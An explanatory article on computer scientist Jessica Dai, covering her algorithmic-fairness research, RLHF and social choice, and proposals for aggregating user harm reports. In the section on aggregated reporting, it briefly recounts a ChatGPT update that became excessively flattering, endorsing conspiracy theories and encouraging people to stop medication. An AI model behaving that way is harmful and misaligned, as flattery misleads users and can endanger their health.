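# Jessica Dai: fairness research, doctoral work at UC Berkeley, and Reboot

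## Her career and the ideas her research uses

Jessica Dai is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, where she began a PhD in 2022. Her early research was mostly on algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions treat different groups of people and how to measure and reduce unjustified differences. Her later work is about how to find out what an AI system does to people once they are using it. She is also an editor and essayist. In 2020, when both were undergraduates, she and Jasmine Sun started Reboot, a publication and community about technology, as Sun recalled in Reboot's *By And For Technologists*.

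Among people who follow debates about AI, Dai is probably best known for her essay *The Artificiality of Alignment*, which Reboot published in October 2023. The Gradient, an online AI magazine founded by Stanford researchers, also ran it. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Dai argued that the leading companies' approach to alignment was better suited to building products than to preventing catastrophe. Her more recent work is empirical. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum to study how ChatGPT had affected its users.

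At least one other person in the same industry shares her name. AI Infra Summit's *Jessica Dai* is a field application engineer who builds demonstrations of language models on server hardware.

### From Brown to Berkeley

Dai studied computer science at Brown University. In 2023, when Reboot introduced its editorial board, she said she had been "bored to tears" at her first tech job in the summer of 2018. An essay by Everest Pipkin, "It Was Raining in the Data Center", caught her interest that summer and made her think of the internet as a set of physical systems with material stakes. She later spent a year working on Brown's Socially Responsible Computing program, and Reboot started near the end of that year. In an undated profile for Reboot, she described the publication as a complement to the program's curriculum-based approach. She also noted that Reboot came before almost all of her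 research.

Dai was already presenting research in February 2020, when AAAI-20, a large international AI conference in New York, held its first Undergraduate Consortium. She and another Brown student, Pazia Bermudez-Silverman, both presented there. Their advisor was Sarah M. Brown, a postdoctoral researcher at Brown's Data Science Initiative, according to Brown CS News' *Brown CS Undergraduates Dai And Bermudez-Silverman Present Their Work*. The reviewers looked for a significant personal contribution to an AI research project, and considered what the student and the consortium would gain from each other and what the advisors thought. They accepted 16% of applications, a rate that is hard to interpret without the number of applicants. Dai's project concerned "fair" algorithms trained on data that do not represent the people the algorithms will later be used on. The event also offered students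 a way into graduate school through criticism of their work, career advice and a chance to meet prospective advisors.

While still at Brown, Dai also worked with Zachary Lipton's machine learning group at Carnegie Mellon University, the ACMI Lab. In her lab profile from those years, she named fairness as her main subject and said she was also excited about robustness (whether a model still works when its inputs change) and interpretability (whether people can understand how it works). The collaboration led to a paper with Lipton and Sina Fazelpour at the 2021 Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society. Fazelpour's ACMI Lab page describes him as a postdoctoral fellow in the philosophy department who was also affiliated with the machine learning department.

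In Reboot's *State of Play* in 2022, Sun wrote that over the past year Dai had combined a full-time job, at an employer Sun did not name, with machine learning research and running Reboot's editorial team. Sun also announced that Dai was stepping back from the newsletter to begin her PhD in computer science at Berkeley. An online bibliography titled *Jessica Dai* lists two papers under 2021 and two under 2022.

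Dai has repeatedly written papers with two Berkeley researchers, Nika Haghtalab and Benjamin Recht. Haghtalab is an assistant professor who works on the theory of machine learning and on algorithmic economics, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Nika Haghtalab*. Recht is a machine learning researcher whom Dai also thanked for helping to shape her 2023 essay. ML Anthology's *Dai, Jessica* lists her publications up to 2025, including at least two papers with Haghtalab and at least one with Recht. Both also co-wrote the 2026 study of Reddit posts. Either could be her doctoral advisor, but co-authorship does not establish that, and the 2026 paper lists them only as authors.

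Dai was probably still a doctoral student in late 2026, at the start of her fifth year, though the direct evidence stops in June. That month, she gave a Berkeley affiliation and email address on the Reddit paper, which was due to appear at ICML, a major machine learning conference. BAIR (2026), Berkeley's AI research lab, did not include her in its showcase of the year's PhD graduates, and she is also absent from *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026), a June list of Berkeley theses. These absences are weak evidence because both lists have gaps. Kunhe Yang, a student of Haghtalab's, appears only in the showcase, and Alexander Pan appears only in the list of theses.

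### Classifiers, thresholds and two kinds of fairness

Much of Dai's early research is about classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories, such as loan applications into "approve" and "refuse". Often, a model first gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that they will repay. The lender then chooses a cut-off, called the decision threshold, and approves everyone whose score reaches it. *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues, 2022), which Dai co-wrote, uses f(x, g) for the score of an applicant from group g with characteristics x, and τ for the threshold. The classifier approves the applicant when f(x, g) ≥ τ.

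The choice of threshold can decide whether a lender treats two groups alike. Suppose that in group A half the applicants score 0.8 and half score 0.4, while in group B half score 0.6 and half score 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves half of each group. If the lender becomes more cautious and raises the threshold to 0.7 without changing the model, half of group A still get loans but nobody in group B does. As Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues point out, people who use classifiers typically adjust the threshold, so they may not learn much about the next setting from a check at a single one.

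To say what "treating two groups alike" means, researchers compare rates:

- The positive rate is the share of all applicants in a group whom the lender approves.
- The true-positive rate is the share approved among those who would repay.
- The false-positive rate is the share approved among those who would not repay.

A classifier satisfies demographic parity when each group has the same positive rate, which is the share of the group that receives the favourable decision. It satisfies equalized odds when the groups have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate. The gap between the groups' rates measures how far a classifier falls short of either criterion. For demographic parity at threshold τ, the gap is |PR_a(τ) − PR_b(τ)|, the absolute difference between the positive rates of groups a and b.

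These criteria can conflict even when a lender makes no mistakes. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 loan applicants, and 50 in group A and 30 in group B would repay. An all-knowing lender approves exactly those 80 people. The approval rates are 50% and 30%, which violates demographic parity. Equalized odds holds, because in both groups the lender approves everyone who would repay and nobody who would not.

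Now suppose the lender wants demographic parity and still plans to make 80 loans. It has to approve 40 people in each group, so it turns away 10 people in group A who would have repaid and lends to 10 people in group B who will not repay.

| Policy | Group | Approved | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve exactly those who would repay | A | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Approve exactly those who would repay | B | 30% | 100% | 0% |
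| Approve 40 in each group | A | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| Approve 40 in each group | B | 40% | 100% | 14% |

A more accurate lender would face the same conflict. Let t be the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, and suppose equalized odds holds, so that both groups have the same t and f. The approval rate is 0.5t + 0.5f in group A and 0.3t + 0.7f in group B. These are equal only if 0.2t = 0.2f, which means t = f. The lender would then approve people who would repay and people who would not at the same rate, as a lottery would. So whenever the groups repay at different rates, a lender whose decisions are better than a lottery cannot satisfy both criteria.

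Which one to give up is partly a moral question. Someone who thinks the gap between 50 and 30 is the result of injustice, such as a history of lower wages, has a reason to want demographic parity. Someone who thinks a lender's duty is to treat applicants with the same prospects alike will lean towards equalized odds.

A lender can check demographic parity by counting approvals, but to check equalized odds it must know who would repay, and its records may be wrong. Suppose 40 people in group B would repay, but the records wrongly mark 10 of them as bad risks. If the lender approves the other 30, its records show a true-positive rate of 100%, while the real rate is 75%. The lender then appears to satisfy equalized odds when it does not. Dai was already concerned with this kind of problem at the AAAI consortium. She told Brown CS News that her account of bias covered historical or systemic inequity,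 poor collection, sampling and labelling of data, and any combination of these.

### Learning from preferences, and combining them

Dai's later writing deals with chatbots. A chatbot's answer usually can't be checked against an outcome, as a prediction about a loan can be checked against whether the borrower repaid it, so developers rely on people's opinions. In her 2023 essay, Dai explained how they do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers begin with a base model, which has learned from a large body of text and can answer questions, but might also produce obscenities. The base model generates two responses to the same request, and a person picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, the preference model, to predict which responses people will favour. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that the preference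 model scores highly.

Dai wrote that OpenAI used human judges in this way for ChatGPT, while Anthropic had an AI system make the comparisons for Claude, a variant known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. She added that both companies asked for much the same qualities: helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty (or, in OpenAI's papers, truthfulness).

Preference models commonly score each response and predict that a person will prefer response a to response b with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))), where r(a) and r(b) are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. If judges choose a 60% of the time, the best-fitting lead for a is about 0.4 points. This lead is the same whether 60% of people firmly prefer a and 40% firmly prefer b, or everybody is nearly indifferent and leans slightly towards a. In the first case, the chatbot will tend to disappoint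 a sizeable minority, but the scores do not show that this minority exists. Dai made the general point in her essay that collecting more comparisons may eventually give developers a reliable picture of what people want, but only if one standard of what is better holds for everybody.

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine people's differing preferences into one decision. Economists and political scientists developed it largely with voting in mind. In a footnote to the essay, Dai pointed readers to its best-known result, which Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a single group ranking, and he set three conditions that sound modest. If everyone prefers a to b, the group ranking should put a above b. The group's order of a and b should depend only on how individuals order those two, whatever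 they think of c. No one person's ranking should always determine the group's ranking. Arrow proved that no rule can meet all three conditions. In 2024 Dai and Eve Fleisig, another Berkeley doctoral student, related social choice theory to reinforcement learning from human feedback in a workshop paper, *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*.

For example, three people might rank three chatbot answers from best to worst. Ana ranks them a, b, c; Ben ranks them b, c, a; and Chloe ranks them c, a, b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so the majority preferences form a circle and no answer beats both others. A preference model cannot represent a circle, because it gives each answer a single number. If it were trained on equally many comparisons from each person, it would score all three answers the same, even though each person has a clear favourite.

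## Research begun before Berkeley: fair hiring, unreliable data and explanations

The loan examples so far had a single lender, but in a real market people choose where to apply, and firms may have different policies. In *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance*, Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) simulated a job market in which only some employers adopt a fairness policy, a situation political philosophers call partial compliance. When 40% of employers took part, for example, the benefit was often much less than 40% of the benefit of universal adoption. Applicants' choices could also sort the two groups into separate workplaces.

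### A simulated job market

The market has 50 employers. In each round, 1,250 new applicants arrive, every applicant picks one employer, and each employer hires 10 people. Applicants leave the market when they are hired or after 10 rounds without a job. Each applicant belongs to group A or group B and has a score for perceived skill. Group A's scores come from N(0,1), a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Group B's come from N(−0.3,1), so their average is lower, but the two groups overlap heavily. Dai and colleagues took no position on whether the gap reflects biased assessment or real differences in skill caused by earlier discrimination. They ran the model with group B as 25% of the population and again with 50%.

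Non-compliant employers hire the 10 highest scorers. Compliant employers aim for demographic parity in one of two ways. Under global parity, group B's expected share of an employer's hires equals its share of the population. Under local parity, it equals group B's share of that employer's applicants. Suppose group B is 25% of the population but only 15% of one employer's applicants. Of 10 hires, an average of 2.5 come from group B under global parity and 1.5 under local parity. If group B were 60% of the applicants, the average would still be 2.5 under global parity but would rise to 6 under local parity.

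Applicants follow one of three strategies:

- Random: they ignore employers' policies.
- Static: group B leans slightly towards compliant employers and group A towards the others, each with a probability of 0.55 before an adjustment for how many employers of each type there are.
- Adaptive: after every round, each group shifts towards the type of employer that accepted a larger share of its applicants.

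The researchers ran ten trials for every number of compliant employers from 0 to 50, let the market settle and compared the groups' hiring rates. With no compliant employers, group B's rate was about 0.75 times group A's. They counted that ratio as zero benefit and a ratio of 1 as the full benefit.

### Tipping points and segregation

When applicants ignored the policies, the benefit grew in proportion to the number of compliant employers. Even a slight preference for compliant employers made the benefit under global parity less than proportional. Group B's applicants shifted towards compliant employers, so the others saw fewer of them and hired fewer than before. The compliant employers could not make up the loss, because global parity fixed group B's share of their jobs. Local parity sets no such limit and did better at every level of compliance. Its benefit was more than proportional when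 group B was 25% of the population, but not when it was 50%.

Adaptive applicants produced sharper jumps:

| Policy of compliant employers | Group B is 25% of the population | Group B is 50% of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Global parity | The first 80% of employers to comply bring about half the benefit | The first 80% bring no benefit |
| Local parity | The first 20% bring almost no benefit; parity is complete at about 30% | Most of the change comes between 40% and 50% |

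Counting jobs explains the local-parity results. The market has 500 openings a round. When group B is a quarter of the population, a ratio of 0.75 gives it about 100 of them, and parity would give it 125. If five employers adopt local parity and group B takes all 50 of their jobs, its other members still find about 50 jobs elsewhere, so its total hardly changes. Once ten employers comply, they have 100 jobs between them, and each further employer adds to group B's total, which reaches 125 when a quarter of employers comply. If group B is half the population, the same arithmetic shows its total rising as the share of employers complying goes from about 43% to 50%.

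A local-parity employer accepts the same fraction of its applicants from each group, while an employer that looks only at scores accepts a larger fraction of group A. Segregation arises because this gives group B a reason to leave the score-only employers and group A a reason to go to them. Once 20% of employers complied, group B applied almost exclusively to the compliant ones. Group A applied almost exclusively to the others until compliance reached 26%. The non-compliant employers ended up hiring no one from group B, even though nobody in the model wanted segregation. Group B's share at non-compliant employers also fell steeply under global parity. That share never came close to zero under the static strategy.

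So hiring rates across the whole market can be equal while the groups work in different places. Dai and colleagues pointed out that this undercuts a common argument for affirmative action, that it brings people from different groups together.

In the simulation, adaptive applicants under global parity keep moving until their group has the same chance at both types of employer. An auditor who compares acceptance rates may then conclude that the two types behave alike, although only one has a fairness policy. Dai and her co-authors cited an audit of Pymetrics, a hiring platform, as too narrow because it considered only the applicants Pymetrics received. They argued that auditors should examine a firm's actual policy and compare the firm with its competitors.

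They did not present the model as realistic or draw policy recommendations from it. All its jobs are alike, wages play no part, applicants respond to acceptance rates that real job seekers rarely know, and all compliant employers use the same policy. The tipping points depend heavily on these assumptions and on the number of jobs, so a figure such as 30% is no guide to a real labour market. The mechanism, by which one firm's policy can change who applies to its competitors, is more likely to hold in real markets.

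Later research found that having several firms in a market can make it more or less fair. In the lending market simulated in *Systemic Fairness* (2023), the gap between the groups' true-positive rates was smaller with two lenders than it would have been with either lender alone. *Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz, 2025) showed that a market can be unfair even if every firm in it uses a fair classifier. Suppose two lenders each approve half of the creditworthy applicants in both groups. If the lenders decide independently about group A but always agree about group B, 75% of creditworthy applicants in group A get at least one offer, compared with 50% in group B. This problem is more serious than partial compliance because it would remain even if every firm complied.

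In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4 million real job applications from 3 million people, all screened by one vendor's algorithms. They found that 25.87% of applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on their group by US employment discrimination standards. The figures do not test the tipping points in Dai's simulation, which modelled employers with different policies rather than a shared vendor. They do show that outcomes can differ considerably between positions even when one vendor supplies the algorithms.

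### Wrong labels and changing conditions

The hiring simulation took applicants' scores as given. Before the AAAI consortium, Dai had also begun working with Sarah M. Brown on what happens when the data behind such scores are unreliable. In 2020 Dai told Brown CS that simply changing the demographic make-up of a dataset had unpredictable effects on "fair" algorithms.

Later that year, Brown and Dai studied two problems together in *Label Bias, Label Shift*. A label is the recorded answer a model learns from, such as "has the disease". Label bias means the labels are systematically wrong for some group, for instance because doctors often miss a disease in women. Label shift means the true share of positive cases changes after training, such as when the disease spreads.

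They modelled label bias as random flipping of labels. A truly negative case in the advantaged group A is labelled positive with probability ρ_A, and a truly positive case in group B is labelled negative with probability ρ_B. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom 300 are truly positive, and both probabilities are 10%. The records then show 370 positives in group A and 270 in group B, a gap of 10 percentage points, even though the true rates are equal.

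Brown and Dai used synthetic data and a modified set of 1994 US census records. They tested ordinary logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and five methods for making such a model fairer. Most combinations of method and measure held up well against both problems, with two notable exceptions on the synthetic data. With Calibrated Equalized Odds, which adjusts a finished model's outputs, the results depended much more on whether group A's labels were also flipped in the training data than on how many labels were wrong. With Reweighing, which gives some training examples more weight than others, a model that was fair on the true labels could look unfair if the test data had errors in both groups.

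These results depend on a model of bias that assumes the two groups truly have the same share of positive cases, so that any recorded gap between them is an error. Brown and Dai also warned that researchers' choice of bias model could change the results.

Brown and Dai's mostly reassuring finding did not hold up under harsher tests. They had flipped at most 25% of labels in the synthetic data and 40% in the census data. In *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, Sharma, Deshpande and Shah (2023) flipped up to 90% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels, and in other tests removed up to 90% of its positive or negative examples. Many fairness methods became much less fair and less accurate as the bias grew. A plain logistic regression trained on correct data was often both fairer and more accurate than these methods.

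Reweighing was among the few methods that stayed stable. This is compatible with its earlier failure, because Sharma and colleagues left the test data clean, while Brown and Dai's trouble with reweighing came from errors in the test data. Reweighing may produce a sound model that looks unfair when tested on biased data.

### Explanations that work better for some groups

Dai also worked with Himabindu Lakkaraju, a Harvard professor whose CV lists Dai as a former research intern. With Sohini Upadhyay of Harvard and Stephen Bach of Brown, they studied post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after a model has been trained. One popular method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a case and measures how the model's output changes. It then fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to the results to show which features, such as income or age, seem to matter most near that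 case.

In *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* (2021), Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues showed how such an explanation can mislead without anyone intending it to. In their example, a model approves majority applicants when a feature exceeds 5 and minority applicants when it exceeds 6. If the groups were the same size, a single rule fitted to everyone would have a cut-off of about 5.5, which is wrong for both. When the minority was 27% of the population, LIME's cut-off was close to 5. The explanation would then wrongly imply that the model had approved a minority applicant with a value of 5.5.

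They proposed measuring the mismatch |M(f) − M(E_f)|, where M is a measure of group fairness, f is the model and E_f is the surrogate. If the model's approval rates differ by 20 percentage points between groups and the surrogate's differ by only 5, the mismatch is 15 points. The explanation is meant to reflect the model's fairness accurately, so a good explanation of an unfair model should show that unfairness.

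LIME already looks for a surrogate that is both simple and faithful to the model. Dai and her co-authors added a penalty for the mismatch and tested it on COMPAS, a dataset used in research on predicting reoffending. They measured the mismatch with demographic parity because the altered copies are not real people and have no true outcomes, which are needed to calculate error rates. They called the results promising but offered the method mainly to provoke discussion.

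The group then worked with Ulrich Aïvodji of the Université du Québec à Montréal to study whether explanations are equally good for everyone. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor whose diagnostic model relies on irrelevant details, such as the name of the hospital. If the explanations reveal this for men but not for women, the doctor will learn to distrust the model only when treating men.

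They tested six explanation methods on three datasets, with groups defined by sex or race. On each dataset, they applied each method to a logistic regression and a neural network, which gave 36 settings. The table lists their measures and how often the two groups' averages differed significantly.

| Measure | What it checks | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth fidelity | Whether the explanation's top five features match the model's own | 2 of 18 |
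| Prediction-gap fidelity | How far the output moves after small changes to features outside the top five | 11 of 36 |
| Stability | How much the explanation changes when the case changes slightly | 5 of 36 |
| Consistency | How much it changes when the method runs again on the same case | 1 of 36 |
| Sparsity | How many features the explanation treats as important | 11 of 36 |

Of 162 tests, 30 (18.5%) found a difference, and 56% of the settings had at least one such difference. At the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about eight positive tests, so the pattern is probably real. But each test used only five random splits of the same data, so any single result is weak evidence. The rates also varied by method, from 3.7% of tests for MAPLE to 29.6% for SHAP and 33.3% for Integrated Gradients.

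Explanations can differ between groups without being faulty. For example, an explanation may list more features for one group because the model uses more of them. The experiments had no human participants, so they could not show whether worse explanations lead to worse decisions. Dai and colleagues said that studies with people were necessary.

Fairness of explanations has since become a research field of its own. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, points out that a model's outputs can meet every standard fairness criterion while its reasoning is unfair. It proposes that people from different groups who are alike in every relevant respect should receive the same distribution of explanations. This differs from the goal of the 2021 paper. Faithful explanations of a discriminatory model would correctly fail this test, but a method that hid the discrimination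 could pass. The test therefore needs a separate check that the explanations are faithful, and the survey discusses the drawbacks of relying on post hoc methods to certify fairness.

### Fairness at every threshold

In 2022, the year she moved to Berkeley, Dai co-wrote the paper on decision thresholds with Kweku Kwegyir-Aggrey and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown, A. Feder Cooper of Cornell, and John Dickerson and Keegan Hines of the company Arthur AI. A lender who changes the threshold can turn a fair classifier into an unfair one, so Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues aimed to make the scores fair at every threshold. Scores satisfy what they call distributional parity when the gap between two groups' rates, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, is zero.

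Their method, geometric repair, starts from the original scores f and a fully repaired version f*. In f*, people at the same rank within their own groups get the same score, which is an average of the two groups' scores at that rank, weighted by group size. The method then mixes the two versions:

f_λ = (1 − λ)f + λf*

Here λ, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of repair. In the earlier loan example, half of group A scored 0.8 and half 0.4, while half of group B scored 0.6 and half 0.2. If the groups are the same size, full repair gives the upper half of each group 0.7 and the lower half 0.3. With λ = 0.5, group A's scores become 0.75 and 0.35, and group B's become 0.65 and 0.25. This partial repair reduces the average gap in approval rates from 0.2 to 0.1, and full repair removes it.

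Full repair always achieves demographic parity, but it can overshoot for criteria that depend on true outcomes, such as equal true-positive rates. The best λ for these criteria may be one that gives only partial repair. The authors proved that the average gap is a convex function of λ, which means that its graph never bends downwards. Once a simple search can no longer reduce the gap by adjusting λ slightly, it has therefore found the smallest gap.

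As λ rises, each person's score changes linearly. For true-positive rates, the average gap over all thresholds equals the average difference in score between people at the same rank among those in each group who would repay. Each difference shrinks steadily and may then grow again, tracing all or part of a V. An average of such curves is convex, so the average gap is convex in λ.

In a test of predicting whether people earned more than $50,000, with race as the group, geometric repair cut the average gap in true-positive rates from 0.219 to 0.025. The best λ was about 0.73. The model's AUC, the chance that it scores a random high earner above a random lower earner, fell only from 0.834 to 0.816. In a test with sex as the group and equalized odds as the goal, the gap fell only from 0.035 to 0.032. A rival method cut it to 0.026, but its AUC was 0.769, against 0.882 for geometric repair.

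The proof guarantees the best result only among mixtures of f and f*, so some other model might do better. Choosing λ for any goal except demographic parity also requires correct labels, so the errors that Brown and Dai studied could lead to the wrong value.

Even scores that are fair at every threshold do not guarantee fair decisions if people can overrule them. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2023) studies a form of partial compliance in which one person follows an algorithm's advice in some cases but not others. Suppose a loan officer approves 40% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 60% in another, and an algorithm recommends approving 70% of both. If the officer follows it only for the favoured group, the gap grows from 20 to 30 percentage points. If the algorithm instead recommends 50% for both, the gap narrows whether the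 officer follows it for one group or both.

Ge and colleagues worked out which recommendations are safe in this sense no matter which ones the person chooses to follow. They also proved that an algorithm sometimes cannot be safe, fair on its own and more accurate than the unaided person at once. They argued that it may then be better to drop the requirement that the algorithm be fair on its own. In simulations with sentencing data from 170 Virginia judges, a policy designed to be safe did well on both fairness and accuracy.

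## Doctoral research at Berkeley: finding harm through users' reports

At Berkeley, Dai has written several theoretical papers about learning from incomplete information. With Paula Gradu of Berkeley and Christopher Harshaw of MIT, she studied experiments in which participants arrive one at a time, as in some drug trials. If outcomes are typically four times as large under treatment as under placebo, giving the treatment to 80% of participants can halve the variance of the estimated effect, but researchers rarely know this ratio in advance. In *Clip-OGD* (2023), they proposed a method that adjusts the split as results come in, and proved that its precision approaches that of the best fixed split as the experiment grows. In *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?* (2024), Dai, Bailey Flanigan, Haghtalab, Meena Jagadeesan and Chara Podimata considered algorithms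 that learn what to recommend from visible reactions such as likes. They proved that even when an algorithm's goal matches users' welfare exactly, it may show some content more often, or less often, merely because people react to it more. With Haghtalab and Eric Zhao, Dai also studied forecasts that should be reliable for every group in a population, when the groups are clusters in the data and nobody knows exactly who belongs to which. In *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (2024), which appeared at ICML in 2025, they proved that allowing for all plausible groupings at once can be better than identifying the clusters first. The guaranteed error over T forecasts then grows as T^(1/2) instead of T^(2/3), even if the clusters overlap.

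### From single complaints to a pattern

Someone refused a loan usually can't tell whether the bank also turns away other people like them. Dai, Gradu, Recht and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, another Berkeley researcher, proposed a way to find out from people's complaints in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025).

The organisation that runs the database sees only reports from people who believe a particular system harmed them, whereas many fairness audits need a record of everyone's outcomes. A report can be just a claim of harm and a few characteristics, such as the person's age, sex and race. The organisation must also know the make-up of the whole eligible population, such as everyone who applied for a loan.

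It then compares each group's share of the reports, μ_G, with its share of the population, μ_G⁰, and tests for evidence that μ_G > βμ_G⁰, where β is a multiple the organisation chooses. If women over 65 are 10% of applicants and β is 1.5, it tests for evidence that they send more than 15% of the reports.

A group might also send more reports because its members are more willing to complain, so the method needs an assumption about reporting. Suppose that, for each case of harm, a group sends at most b times as many reports as the population average. If its share of reports is at least β times its share of the population, its rate of harm is at least β/b times the average. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, that is 1.4 times the average. But b cannot be estimated from the reports alone, so a sceptic who thinks the group complains 75% more readily than average could dismiss the finding.

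Reports arrive over time, and the organisation wants to notice a problem early. If it ran an ordinary statistical test after every report, it would probably get a false alarm eventually. Dai and colleagues avoided this by using sequential tests, which remain valid however often someone checks them. They favoured one that works like a series of bets.

Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on whether each new report will come from group G. The odds are fair if the group sends exactly βμ_G⁰ of the reports. Suppose this is 20%, and the gambler's money grows by 40% when a report comes from the group and shrinks by 10% when it does not. If the group really sends 20% of the reports, the gambler breaks even on average. If it sends 50%, the money tends to grow by about 12% per report. In general, each report multiplies the money by

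1 + λ(x − βμ_G⁰)

where x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise. The stake λ is between 0 and 1, and the method adjusts it using earlier reports.

If the group's share of reports is no higher than βμ_G⁰, the chance that the money ever reaches $1/α is at most α, no matter how long the betting continues. To test several groups, the method runs a separate bet for each and multiplies the target by the number of groups. With 29 groups and α = 10%, it flags a group when the money reaches $290, and the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group is at most 10%. In the example above, a group that sends half the reports would typically reach the target after about 50 reports. The guarantee covers only a group's share of the reports, so whether they reflect real harm still depends on the assumption about who complains.

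### Tests on vaccine and mortgage data

The researchers first tried the method on VAERS, the US government's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System. Patients can report possible side effects to it, while manufacturers and health professionals must submit reports. COVID-19 vaccines are now well known to raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in young men.

Dai and colleagues replayed the myocarditis reports in the order they arrived. With β = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on May 8, after 241 reports. The researchers chose β = 2 on the assumption that no group would send mistaken reports at more than twice the average rate for all reports. If so, any group above that level must include some real cases.

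They already knew which side effect to look for, but they argued that case studies from early 2021 could have drawn attention to myocarditis, and the test could then have identified who was most at risk. They thought the test might have identified young men sooner than researchers did, but they weren't certain.

The mortgage test combined real lending decisions with simulated reports. Journalists at The Markup had found racial disparities in US loan approvals from 2019, even after accounting for applicants' finances. Dai and her co-authors took about 183,000 refusals by three of the largest lenders. They counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and simulated three patterns of complaint. The table gives the average number of reports before the betting test flagged its first group, and that group's true rate of harmful refusals as a multiple of the average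 rate.

| Who complains | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | True rate of harm | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | True rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with strong finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone whom the lender refuses | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with weak finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

Setting β at 1.2 to look for a harm rate 20% above average assumes that all groups complain equally readily. None of the three simulated patterns met that assumption, but the flagged groups still faced much more harm than average. A faster test with a weaker guarantee was less reliable, and in one setting the groups it flagged first had an average harm rate only 5% above the norm. These results are encouraging, but simulated patterns cannot show how refused borrowers would behave.

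### Aggregated individual reporting

The statistical test is one way to carry out a broader proposal, which Dai, Raji, Recht and Irene Chen first released in June 2025. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argued that people's experiences should be part of post-deployment evaluation, the study of a system's effects once people are using it. They proposed a mechanism with three parts, all of which VAERS already has:

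- **Individual reporting:** people whom a particular system affects describe what happened to them. A VAERS report includes the vaccine, the side effect and the patient's demographic details.
- **Aggregation:** an administrator combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves. The two federal health agencies that run VAERS look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine.
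- **Action:** certain results lead the administrator to act. The agencies can begin further research or notify the public.

By contrast, Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement or legislation that had resulted from patterns across complaints in the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's database, although academic researchers had found troubling ones. The bureau forwards each complaint to the financial company concerned, which must respond, so customers may get an answer. Existing databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about many unrelated systems, so they can't give a detailed picture of any one system.

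Reports can also reveal problems that developers did not think to test for. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it excessively flattering. Users posted examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and her co-authors argued that Twitter had roughly aggregated these reports, because the examples were funny or alarming enough to spread. A fault that affects few people or produces less striking examples might never get that attention.

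They also argued that people who live with AI systems should have a way to object after release, much as citizens of a democracy can object to what a government does after an election and withdraw their consent. Proposals for "democratic" AI mostly concern how the public could influence a model during development.

VAERS is a favourable precedent because some people have a duty to report and a regulator can act on the results. The comparison is weakest where nobody has to respond. Dai and colleagues acknowledged that developers could ignore the findings, that outside organisations might run out of money, and that reports could be too few, biased or malicious. They replied that these were reasons to design the systems carefully, and that researchers would have to build some systems to learn how serious the problems were. FairFare, which collects pay data from ride-share drivers, may be closer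 to what an outside group could do with AI. Drivers used its statistics to organise, and the figures influenced legislation.

*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how patchy such reports can be. It studies software that turns conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes. The team, from Berkeley and UC San Francisco, examined 50,123 appointments by 470 physicians in a large US hospital system. Only 55 of the physicians left written feedback, for a total of 467 comments. Of the 390 comments that concerned safety, 72 were about medication errors, such as wrong names or doses, and 67 were about sleep medicine, apparently because one specialist commented so often. The team treated the comments as signs that problems existed and did not estimate how common they were. Physicians may correct errors without reporting them, so a note that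 drew no comment was not necessarily accurate.

### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

Dai and her co-authors knew of no public reporting system of this kind in mainstream use for AI, but users have discussed ChatGPT on Reddit since the day after its launch. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Sean Garcia, Emma Pierson, Recht and Haghtalab used those discussions as informal feedback. They used 137,154 posts that 89,346 users wrote between December 2022 and November 2025.

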